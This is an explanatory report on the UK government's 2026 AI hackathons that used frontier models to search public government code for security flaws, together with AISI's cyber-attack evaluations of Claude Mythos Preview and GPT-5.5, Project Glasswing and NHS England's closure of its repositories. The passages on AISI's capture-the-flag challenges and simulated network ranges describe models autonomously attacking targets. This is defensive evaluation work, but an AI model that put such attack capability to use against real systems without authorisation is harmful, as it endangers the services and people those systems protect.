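# The UK government's 2026 AI hackathons and the 407 security findings in its code

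## What the hackathons were, and what a reader needs to know first

In spring 2026, nine UK government organisations used frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, to look for security weaknesses in source code they had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a joint body that helps departments deal with cyber threats, led the work as a series of weekly, in-person hackathons over about a month, and published a case study on 12 June 2026. According to GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, participants identified 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model charges. The programme then grew, and by December it had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026).

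The press called the events "AI hackathons", as in the headline of Muncaster's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026). A hackathon is a short, intensive event at which programmers work together on a shared task. Participants in these hackathons used AI to examine the government's own code, rather than attacking AI systems as people do at some other hackathons. The flaws were in ordinary software of the kind that runs public services. Muncaster also wrote of "vulnerabilities" where GC3 had counted "findings", and the two terms mean different things.

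### Repositories, vulnerabilities and findings

A repository holds a software project's code and the history of every change to it. Public repositories are usually on GitHub, a website where anyone can read them. The history matters for security because if a developer types a password into a file on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, anyone who can read the repository can still find the password in Monday's version.

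Suppose a council lets residents renew parking permits online and keeps the page's code in a public repository. A resident logs in and notices that the web address ends in her permit number, 1041. She changes it to 1042 and sees her neighbour's name, address and car registration. The code checks that she has logged in, but not that the permit is hers. This is a vulnerability, a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something they aren't permitted to do.

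A finding is one reported weakness, such as "the permit page shows any record to any logged-in user", with the file name and line number. If two tools both reported that missing check, there would be two findings but only one vulnerability. A third tool might report a flaw on the payment page that turns out to be harmless, and that would count as a finding too. The total number of findings therefore doesn't measure how many real and serious weaknesses the code has.

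The next step after discovery is triage, which means sorting findings by whether they are real and how urgently they need attention. For the permit page, someone logs in with a test account, changes the number and checks whether another person's record appears. If it does, the finding is real. Its urgency depends on what the records contain, who can reach the page, and how easily a stranger could run through every number. The finding then goes to the team that runs the service, which writes a fix (perhaps a single line comparing the permit's owner with the person logged in), has a colleague review it, tests it and releases a new version.

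Security staff call this last stage remediation, which means removing the weakness or making it impossible to exploit. It ends when the live service runs the corrected code. A correction that exists only on GitHub doesn't protect residents, and if the repository is public, it may show an attacker where the weakness is. If the fix will take time, the council can add a compensating control, a separate safeguard that limits the harm while the weakness remains. For instance, it could lock any account that opens more than five permits in a minute. Copying the whole register would then be slow, and the team might reasonably deal with something else first.

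### Scanners and AI agents

Programmers have long used conventional programs called scanners to look for weaknesses in code automatically. A scanner checks code against fixed rules, so it gives the same result whenever the code and rules are the same. One hackathon team used four scanners. Gitleaks searches a repository and its history for text that looks like a password or an access key. Trivy, among other things, compares the outside components that a project uses with lists of versions known to be unsafe. Semgrep looks for patterns in the code, such as a command built directly from what a visitor typed. Hadolint checks the instruction files that developers write to package software for a server.

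All of this is quick and takes few resources, and it is probably the right method for finding a leaked key or an outdated component. It works less well on the permit page, where the faulty code looks like correct code with one line missing and contains nothing suspicious. A general rule can't detect the missing line because it doesn't account for permits having owners.

An AI agent works differently. It is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as file search or a command line. Given the permit service, it might open the page's code and find that the permit number comes from the web address. It would then follow that number into the file that queries the database, search for a check against the logged-in user, and find none. It would hypothesize that one resident can read another's record. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reported that the models traced vulnerabilities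 across the boundaries between services, which it said traditional scanners cannot do. It also reported that they connected technical detail with business logic, meaning the service's own rules, such as who may see which permit. The claim about scanners is a little too strong, since some conventional tools do follow data from file to file within a program. But they use rules written in advance, which rarely take into account the purpose of a particular council service.

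The agent's hypothesis may be wrong. A separate gateway, whose code is in another repository, might already reject requests for other people's permits. Because the agent hasn't seen the gateway, it would then report a flaw that no attacker could use. A reported weakness that isn't real is called a false positive. Scanners produce them too, for example by flagging a made-up password in a test file. A scanner repeats its mistakes, and a rule can silence them, but an agent may report different things on two runs over the same code. It may also give a plausible explanation for an error, so someone has to read and check what it says.

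Each run of a model also costs money. Suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages somewhat less than a word in English, for both what the model reads and what it writes. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading a 100,000-line project once takes about a million tokens, and an agent following a lead will often open the same file several times. The bill therefore depends on how much code a team gives the agent and how much it lets the agent explore.

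Two public reference lists supply most of the common names for the weaknesses that either kind of tool reports. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a numbered catalogue of several hundred types of weakness. The missing check on the permit page is CWE-639, in which a user gets past an authorisation check by altering an identifier. (The similar abbreviation CVE belongs to a list of particular flaws in particular products, the sort of list scanners use to check for outdated components.) OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its Top 10, a much shorter list of the most important risks in web applications. The permit flaw comes under "broken access control", which ranked first in the 2021 edition. One hackathon team had a model check source code against both lists. People and models can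 use the lists as a guide to what to look for in code, and departments can use them to recognise that they have the same problem.

### Who answers for what

GC3 began in the Cabinet Office in 2023. It coordinates the response to critical cross-government threats, vulnerabilities and incidents, and mainly serves central departments and their arm's-length bodies (the agencies and other public bodies that departments sponsor), according to the Government Security Group's *Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3)*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took on responsibility for government cyber security in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *New cross-government cyber unit announced*. By the time of the hackathons, GC3 was part of the Government Cyber Unit, a new central team inside DSIT, and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly sponsored it.

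The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It gives expert advice, assesses threats and coordinates the response to most nationally significant cyber incidents in the public and private sectors. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the government, including their ability to carry out cyber attacks. Specialists from both organisations worked with the hackathon teams, adding their knowledge of attackers and AI models to the teams' knowledge of the code.

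Under DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), each department remains accountable for its own security, and its accounting officer, usually the most senior civil servant, is personally accountable for its cyber risk. DSIT's permanent secretary was responsible for the risks that no single organisation could manage, such as a common weakness that an attacker could exploit at scale. GC3 could bring nine organisations together and give them access to models, but the organisations that ran the services had to decide what to fix and then fix it.

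Soon afterwards, in July 2026, the government broke up DSIT. It moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and the Government Digital Service, which builds shared services such as the GOV.UK website, to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), dated September, includes the Government Cyber Unit. GC3 presumably moved with the unit, although the chart does not list teams at that level. Documents from before and after July can therefore place the same people in different departments.

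### The Government Cyber Action Plan

GC3 presented the hackathons as one way to carry out the Government Cyber Action Plan. DSIT published the plan on 6 January 2026, with more than £210 million of central investment for the new Government Cyber Unit. The plan's overall aim is to secure public services "so they are trustworthy and resilient", and it has four objectives: a better view of the government's cyber risks, central action on risks too severe or complex for one department, a faster response to fast-moving events, and a rapid rise in resilience across the public sector. The government has until April 2027 under the plan to build the unit, its services and its lines of accountability, and until April 2029 to extend them. The hackathons took place a few months into the building phase.

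In 2022 the government set a target for all its organisations to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. In the plan, DSIT conceded that this was not achievable and described the cyber risk to the public sector as "critically high".

Much of the evidence for that judgement had been public for a year in *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. The report drew on the first year of GovAssure, a scheme in which departments assess their own critical systems and independent reviewers check the results. Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 systems, and reviewers examined 58 of them. They found that some basic practices were poorly developed: tracking departments' equipment and software, monitoring them for signs of attack, and planning how to respond to an attack.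 Before 2023 the government had relied on departments' unverified accounts of their own security, so these were its first detailed and reliable figures.

GovAssure left out legacy systems, the ageing technology that departments still use although its makers may no longer support it. Departments reported at least 228 of these systems in March 2024. They rated 63 of them (28%) red for the likelihood and impact of something going wrong, and 120 had no fully funded remediation plan. The 28% in the Action Plan is a different figure, the estimated share of all government technology that is legacy.

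Attacks were meanwhile growing more serious. The National Audit Office reported that the NCSC managed 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. TechRepublic's *UK Launches £210M Cyber Action Plan* (2026) put the number at 204 a year later. These figures cover the whole country, not just the government, but the government's own losses could also be severe. After criminals attacked a supplier of blood tests to hospitals in south-east London in June 2024, two NHS trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

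In *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), Jamie MacColl of RUSI, a defence and security think tank, saw more urgency than before but doubted that the plan's measures and funding would make a difference. The doubt about funding has some precedent. The government allocated £1.3 billion to departments for cyber security and legacy systems in the 2021 Spending Review, but after January 2023 some departments cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities.

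Searching source code could help with only part of this. It can find a missing check on a permit page, but it can't show which forgotten servers a department still runs or whether anyone would notice an intruder on them. The hackathons also covered only public code, which had already been through what the Government Cyber Coordination Centre called extensive scrutiny before publication, and which is unlikely to contain the worst of the legacy problem. Each finding also needs people to check and fix it. In 2023–24, the National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Among specialist security architects in post, 70% were temporary.

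## April and May 2026: stronger models and the dispute over public government code

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company held it back from general release. AISI published its own tests of the model six days later. By the end of the month AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, and found it about as capable. UK public bodies had been publishing their source code on GitHub for about a decade, and an attacker could copy it and analyse it with such a model. In May NHS England, one of the largest of these bodies, began taking its code down, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) advised the whole public sector against doing so.

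### What AISI tested

One of the two kinds of test AISI used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a deliberately weakened target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

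Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

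AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit. Anthropic later priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so an attempt that used the full allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. An attacker might well accept seven failures in ten at that price if nobody noticed them.

AISI's ranges had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that real networks often have, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it network access. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

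AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that day that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but, unlike Mythos, already generally available. AISI's suite had 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. On the expert tasks GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos is probably too small to rank them. The Mythos figure is lower than the 73% of two weeks earlier, presumably because AISI had changed the set of tasks or the number of runs. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete the company-network simulation, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude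 Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. AISI took this as evidence that skill at cyber attacks was emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that builds a strong enough programming model will also get one that is skilled at cyber attacks.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. In mid-May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance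 rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

None of these tests measured how many real flaws a model would find in a large body of ordinary code, or how many false positives it would report. One reason the Government Cyber Coordination Centre gave for the hackathons was that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview first to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read, reuse and change. It wanted defenders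 to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally strong model.

Some of the flaws were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the flaw.

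Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. In Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had rated them.

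Fixing went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the projects, and they had patched 75. It was early in the usual 90-day period for private disclosure, so more patches were on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its model looking formidable, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some of them pointed to GPT-5.5, which did as well on a range of benchmarks. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it also means that more people had access to the capability, so vulnerable code was no safer. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project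 Glasswing* (2026).

### Why the government's code was public

The rule that government code should be published is older than 2017, the date usually given for it. By 2014 a standard required new digital services to "make all new source code open and reusable" or explain convincingly why some of it had to stay closed, according to a reader's comment quoting it under GDS's *When is it OK not to open all source code* (2014). At a summit in Paris in 2016, the UK committed to making code open source by default. In September 2017 it published *Open Source guidance*, on which code to open and how to do it securely. NCSC staff were among those who reviewed that advice, according to GDS's *Don’t be afraid to code in the open* (2017). The government's *Service Standard*, which digital services have to meet, still requires them to publish new code.

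Several of the reasons for publishing government code have little to do with security. GDS's *The benefits of coding in the open* (2017) says that developers take more care when they know someone is watching. The public can see where its money goes, and departments have to settle who owns the code before work starts, which helps them keep control of their services. Publishing also saves money. When the housing ministry opened the code of its system for managing Homes for Ukraine data in September 2026, its lead developer explained in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* (Stevens, 2026) that other public bodies could reuse the software instead of building it again. This was four months after the dispute described below, so the policy evidently survived in at least one department.

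Even under the 2017 guidance, teams had to keep passwords and access keys closed, along with fraud detection methods and anything that revealed an unannounced policy, according to UKAuthority's *New documents convey message that open code can be as secure*. They could publish configuration code, database structures and the code that enforces security. Cryptographers similarly publish their algorithms so that others can find mistakes, and keep only the keys secret. *Making source code open and reusable*, the government's manual on the subject, uses the same example and warns that publishing exact software versions makes it easier for attackers to spot outdated ones.

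Officials had heard the security objection many times. GDS's *11 barriers to coding in the open and how to overcome them* (2018) listed "We'll get hacked by open sourcing" first. The usual answer was that attackers gained almost nothing from seeing the code. *Why we code in the open* (2017), by the Ministry of Justice's digital team, called the advantage "negligible". That view was reasonable when a skilled person needed weeks to read a large codebase for flaws, but by April 2026 a model could do much of the reading.

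### NHS England closes its repositories

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had been becoming less supportive of open source before Mythos existed. In December 2025 it removed its open-source policy pages and called this a routine clean-up.

On 29 April 2026, NHS England sent staff an internal guidance note, reportedly numbered SDLC-8. Digital Health News, which had seen the note, reported in *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) that under it "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May. To keep a repository public, a team had to show an "explicit and exceptional need" and get approval from the Engineering Board. Teams had until the end of 6 May to declare that need.

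NHS England wrote in the note that public repositories "materially increase the risk of unintended disclosure" of code, design decisions, configuration details and context, particularly now that AI models such as Mythos could process and reason about code on a large scale. It described its new position as "default-closed" while it assessed the change, and said any publication would be a deliberate, reviewed decision. In public, a spokesperson put it more mildly, saying, "We are temporarily restricting access to some NHS England source code," and that NHS England would still publish code where there was a clear need.

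A warning from the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works to protect open-source software, had prompted the note. The lab had early access to Mythos and found what the *Health Service Journal* (HSJ) called "pretty severe" vulnerabilities. Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, alerted NHS England, according to HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears* (2026). He warned that the flaws could seriously affect services used by the public, but also that they were "not unique to the NHS" and that closing the code "will not improve security". HSJ described the flaws both as being in commonly used software and as being in the NHS's own open-source software. The difference matters because NHS England could hide only its own code, and a component used by thousands of organisations would stay public regardless.

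The most detailed account of the warning's origin comes from opponents of the closures. Kimmich and John (2026) wrote in *Open by Default After AI* that NHS England learned of the flaws through Project Glasswing. Their article, a guest post on the Open Source Security Foundation's website, ends with recommendations from OpenUK, which campaigns for open technology. They openly oppose the closures and acknowledge no good reason for them.

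Nobody has published an agreed count of the closed repositories. The Register reported an order covering "hundreds" (Jones, 2026, *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns*). Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX (the health service's earlier digital unit), counted nearly 200 in mid-May on his blog, shkspr.mobi (*GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source*, 2026). Kimmich and John gave a range of nearly 200 to over 850 as of 17 May, "depending on the source", but did not name the source of the higher figure. The NHS has several separate organisations on GitHub, so the counts may differ partly because people included different organisations or counted at different times. The closures were partial in mid-May.

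The closures continued after the summer. Näder (2026) reports in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that at least 152 more repositories across four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the beginning of September, and that about a third of those organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccinations, screening and general practice, as well as the analysis behind health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns against the closures.

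### The guidance of 14 May

GDS and its parent department, DSIT, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026) three days after NHS England's deadline. Technology leaders in the civil service had raised concerns with them beforehand, according to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*. The GDS and DSIT text doesn't mention NHS England, but it cites "recent public reporting" about organisations that had restricted their repositories as an example of how quickly leaders may resort to blanket closure when they are uncertain.

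GDS and DSIT accepted that published code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase the effect, especially where a team is slow to fix weaknesses. They did not repeat the 2017 claim that attackers gain next to nothing. But they argued that this help to attackers matters less than whether a weakness exists and how quickly someone fixes it. They made four recommendations.

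GDS and DSIT began with a minimum standard for any system that the public can reach. Each repository needs a named owner, a maintenance plan and a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It must contain no passwords, keys or sensitive operational details, and the team needs automatic checks to keep them out. The team must also show that it designed the system securely, run automatic scans and updates, and set deadlines for fixing serious flaws. It should mark and archive unmaintained code, and any live service that still depends on such code needs an owner or has to be shut down. GDS and DSIT said existing policy already assumed all this. A team that falls short should get more staff or retire the system, and may not make the code private instead. The standard is sound, but expensive for a government already short of permanent security staff, and the guidance came with no funding.

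The next recommendation was to keep code open by default. Making everything private adds cost and reduces reuse, and GDS and DSIT warned that it can become a "one-way door", because once outsiders can't see the code, teams let it diverge and add things they would have to remove before publishing it again. They also worried about precedent, since any department could copy a justification as broad as "AI".

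GDS and DSIT asked for any exception to be backed by a short written threat model explaining who the attacker is, what publication adds and how harm would realistically follow. Suppose the parking-permit service's public code shows that the council locks any account that opens more than five permits in a minute. The attacker is anyone with an account, publication reveals the limit, and the harm is that the attacker can copy the register at four permits a minute. That threat is credible, but it justifies moving one number out of the public code, not closing the repository. GDS and DSIT wanted exceptions to be narrow like this, limited in time and regularly re-approved, whereas the NHS England note treated publication as the exception.

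Finally, they told departments to fix flaws faster, because AI shortens the time between someone discovering a flaw and someone exploiting it. This advice also applies to closed code. Anthropic's figures support it, since 530 reports had led to 75 patches.

The guidance gives little evidence for some of its claims. GDS and DSIT attributed their central claim, that weaknesses and slow fixing drive the risk, to "user research". They gave no figures for how much sooner an attacker finds a flaw with the source code than without it. The dispute depends on that difference, but neither side measured it.

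### What closing the code changes

NHS England did have something to gain from making its code private. An attacker who has the source code can use a model to search it for missing checks on their own computer, as often as they like. Without the code, the model has to send requests to the live service, where someone might notice. A criminal group could also presumably afford the £13,000 that the hackathons cost in model charges. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre acknowledged that open code gives attackers a degree of visibility they can exploit.

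Before the deadline, however, Eden had helped to back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow anyone to republish the copies, as he explained in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026). An attacker who wants the code as it stood in May can probably get it. Critics tend not to mention that the copies go out of date. Code NHS England has written since then is hidden, so closure protects new code better than old, and the protection grows as teams rewrite their services. It least protects old code that nobody updates, where unpatched flaws are most likely to remain.

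The running services also stay exposed. The resident who changed 1041 to 1042 in the permit example found the flaw without seeing any code. Attackers can also send a service malformed input until something breaks, or take apart compiled programs, and AI helps with this too. Anthropic expected its Glasswing partners to use Mythos Preview for "black box testing of binaries", which means testing compiled programs without their source code. A week before the deadline, the Free Software Foundation Europe made the same objection in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) and added that attackers can study the outside components a service depends on.

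If a developer has published a working password or key, closing the repository stops new readers from finding it but doesn't stop people who already have a copy from using it, so the owner has to cancel it. The security company ControlPlane reported finding leaked credentials in UK government code in November, according to Kobie (2026) in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*.

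Closure also deprives defenders of some outside help. Outside researchers can no longer read the code and report what they find, and other public bodies can't reuse it or warn that they have found the same flaw. Harbuz's warning was a report of this kind, at least if some of the flaws were in the NHS's own code. But public code doesn't always get much scrutiny. The OpenBSD flaw survived for 27 years and the FFmpeg flaw for 16, both in widely used public code, and few outsiders had probably ever opened most NHS repositories. Eden described the majority of them as things such as data sets, internal tools and guidance, with nothing in them that could realistically lead to a security incident. If he is right, closing those repositories improved security very little.

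NHS England's closure of its repositories would be easy to defend if it lasted only a few weeks, to allow time to scan the code and fix the worst flaws. Saif Abed, a health cyber security consultant, told Digital Health News that the closure was "a sensible temporary step" and that he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded strategy to follow. But Kimmich and John, writing in September, knew of no published threat model, and in late November Näder saw no sign of a reversal.

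There was also little time to fix the code before attackers could run similarly capable models. In July AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, were four to five months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Kimmich and John, who report these figures, treat them as the strongest argument against closing the code. The figures are also an argument for closing it, because flaws in public code are more dangerous when more attackers have such models. Either way, the short gap means that a pause does little good unless someone fixes the flaws during it.

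On the evidence available, GDS and DSIT had the better argument about blanket closure. NHS England could have closed particular repositories under the existing exceptions, and it has not shown why it had to close hundreds of others. But it was free to ignore the advice. The guidance isn't law, and Kimmich and John concede that GDS enforces its standards inconsistently across a public sector in which NHS England has a good deal of independence.

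### Why the hackathons began with public code

GDS and DSIT had argued that defenders could use the same tools on their own code. For most departments this meant sending the code to a commercial company, since the frontier models ran on their developers' or cloud providers' computers. Before deciding to send private code, a department has to check the files for passwords and sensitive details, and find out what the company may keep and who there can read it.

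Public code had already passed its checks before publication, and model providers could download it like anyone else. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre therefore judged that teams could share it with the providers "with minimal additional review" and start quickly. The hackathons began with public code and left closed-source code for a second phase.

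## Spring 2026: how the teams searched the code

The hackathons took place in person once a week for about a month. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) gave teams from the nine organisations access to frontier models and let them build their own tools for searching public repositories, without prescribing a method. GC3 reported that it built on the approaches that worked best each week. The goal was to find previously unidentified weaknesses and deal with them before an attacker could use them.

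The hackathons were a sensible way to start, because AISI's tests gave a department little guidance on how to search its own code. In a month, nine organisations could try several methods and drop the bad ones after a week. Meeting in person probably helped too, by speeding up discussions that could take days by email. If a model flags a page as open to anyone, for example, a developer on the service may know at once that a gateway blocks access, and an NCSC specialist may know how attackers get around such gateways.

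The format makes the results harder to learn from. Teams borrowed from one another, so a good result in the last week might partly reflect another team's idea from the second. Teams presumably also searched different code, so one with many findings may simply have had worse code. A fair comparison would need two designs run over the same repositories, and GC3 did not report that anyone had done this.

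Meanwhile, the NCSC was telling other organisations not to rush into this kind of exercise. In guidance from May, it advised them to ask first what they were trying to achieve and whether AI was the best way to do it, and warned of legal, operational and staffing risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. GC3 avoided much of the data risk by starting with public code, but the departments still needed enough people to deal with the models' findings.

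### Which models the teams used

At least one department wrote a set of "Claude Skills", which are instruction files for Anthropic's Claude models, so it must have used Claude. This is the only direct evidence of which models the teams used, and it doesn't identify the version. The teams probably used several models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre said the exercise bore out AISI's research that many frontier and near-frontier models perform comparably at scanning code, which it could hardly have concluded if the teams had tried only one.

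The case study mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 once, as examples of recent systems that had brought a "step-change in cyber capabilities", but doesn't say whether any team used either. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, so a team could easily have used it. Mythos is less likely, since Anthropic was restricting access to it. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Wants to Test Its Systems With Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that an AI adviser at HMRC, the tax authority, said on 24 April that the agency was still seeking access to test its own systems. But AISI, whose specialists worked with the teams, had tested Mythos, so someone could still have run it on government code.

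Later statements don't settle which models the teams used. On 2 June the NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, told a conference that the government was using frontier models to discover vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. He named no model in the remarks reported by Witts (2026) in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. Two weeks later Muncaster reported that the US government had just barred non-American users from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that the effect on the hackathons was unclear. The 407 findings are therefore poor evidence for what Mythos can do.

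### Six agents in a row

One team ran each public repository through a pipeline of six AI agents, which it called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent challenged the previous agent's output. The idea is that a model told to find flaws will report many, including some that don't exist, while a model told to disprove a particular flaw will look for evidence against it, such as a check in another file or a setting that blocks the page.

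GC3 published the names and order of the stages but not the instructions for each, so the following example is invented, and its division of work between the stages is a guess based on their names. Suppose the council's parking-permit service has an administration page where staff can download the whole permit register as a spreadsheet. The code for the page fetches the records and sends them, but nothing in that file checks who is logged in.

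The triage agent skims the repository, reports that anyone may be able to download the register, and rates this critical. The worst mistake it could make would be to skip the file, which looks like any other report page, because the later agents work on what they receive and would probably never see it.

The validator opens the file and confirms that the page exists, that it sends out names and addresses, and that the file contains no login check. This removes findings based on misread lines or on files that don't exist, which models sometimes report. But a finding that passes can still be wrong, because the login check may be outside that file.

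The auditor compares the page with the rest of the service and finds that eleven other administration pages call a function that checks for a staff login. This one doesn't, so a developer probably forgot the call. That inference could also be wrong, because the developers may have moved the check into a shared file that covers all twelve pages without deleting the eleven old calls.

The tracer follows a request from the internet to the page, looking for anything that would stop it. It finds no shared login check, but it does find a rule in the web server's settings that accepts requests for administration pages only from the council's own network. With that rule in place, a stranger at home can't reach the page. But the live server's settings may not match those in the repository. For example, somebody may have switched the rule off in March so that a contractor could work from home.

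The judge then lowers the rating from critical to medium, because any employee on the network can download the register but outsiders can't. The judge might be relying too much on the network rule, since an attacker who has taken over one council laptop is on the network too. Finally, the summary agent writes a short report. If it leaves out the network rule to save space, nobody will know to raise the rating again when the rule changes.

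The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) reported a similar case from the hackathons, in which the agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. GC3 did not describe the weakness or the mechanism. The case shows that the design can work as the team intended, but one example can't show how often the downgrades were right. Their accuracy matters because a mistaken downgrade can leave a serious weakness at the bottom of a list, which is usually worse than wasting a reviewer's time on a false positive.

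The team did not let the agents escalate findings by themselves. A team member checked every line, rechecked whether the weakness was exposed, and dealt with false positives. For the permit register, that person could try to open the page on a test copy from outside the council's network, without logging in, and compare the live server's settings with those in the repository. This would take a few minutes and establish whether the page was exposed, which the agents could only infer from the files.

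This example uses invented figures to show what a pipeline like this might gain and lose. Suppose the triage agent forwards 100 candidates, of which 20 are real. The validator, auditor, tracer and judge each discard half of the remaining false candidates and, by mistake, 5% of the remaining real ones. That leaves 5 of the 80 false candidates (80 × 0.5⁴) and about 16 of the 20 real ones (20 × 0.95⁴). The reviewer now reads 21 reports instead of 100, and about three-quarters of them are real instead of a fifth, but the agents have discarded about four real weaknesses before any person could see them.

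This calculation probably overestimates how well the pipeline works, because it assumes that each stage errs independently. If the same model runs every stage, an argument that misleads the validator may well mislead the judge too. If all the agents can see only one repository, none of them will find a safeguard in another. GC3 did not say whether the team used different models at different stages, or how much code outside the repository the agents could read.

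### Scanners first, then a model

Another team began with conventional scanners, including Gitleaks, Trivy, Semgrep and Hadolint, and used a model to investigate what they reported. The scanners look for quite different things:

- Gitleaks looks for passwords and access keys, many of which have a recognisable form (some companies' keys always begin with the same few letters). It can't tell whether a password it finds still works.
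- Trivy looks for outdated components and for unsafe settings in configuration files. It generally can't tell whether the service ever uses the faulty part of a component.
- Semgrep matches patterns in the structure of the code, so a rule still works if a programmer has laid out the same instruction differently. It comes with ready-made rules, and teams can write their own.
- Hadolint checks the instruction files for packaging software and warns, for example, if the program would run with full administrator rights.

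The team combined the results into a ranked document. A model then worked in three stages. In the discovery stage, it treated the scanner results as leads and checked the source code against the OWASP and CWE lists. In the chain-investigation stage, it checked whether an attacker could combine several findings to get into the system, starting a separate sub-agent to investigate each chain. In the triage stage, it confirmed which findings were viable.

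In the same invented example of an administration page, Gitleaks finds an old password for a test database in the repository's history. Trivy reports an outdated spreadsheet component, and Hadolint warns that the service runs with administrator rights. Semgrep reports that the download page builds a database command directly from what visitors type in its search box. None of them reports the missing login check. The team could write a Semgrep rule that every administration page must call the login function, but someone would have to think of it first.

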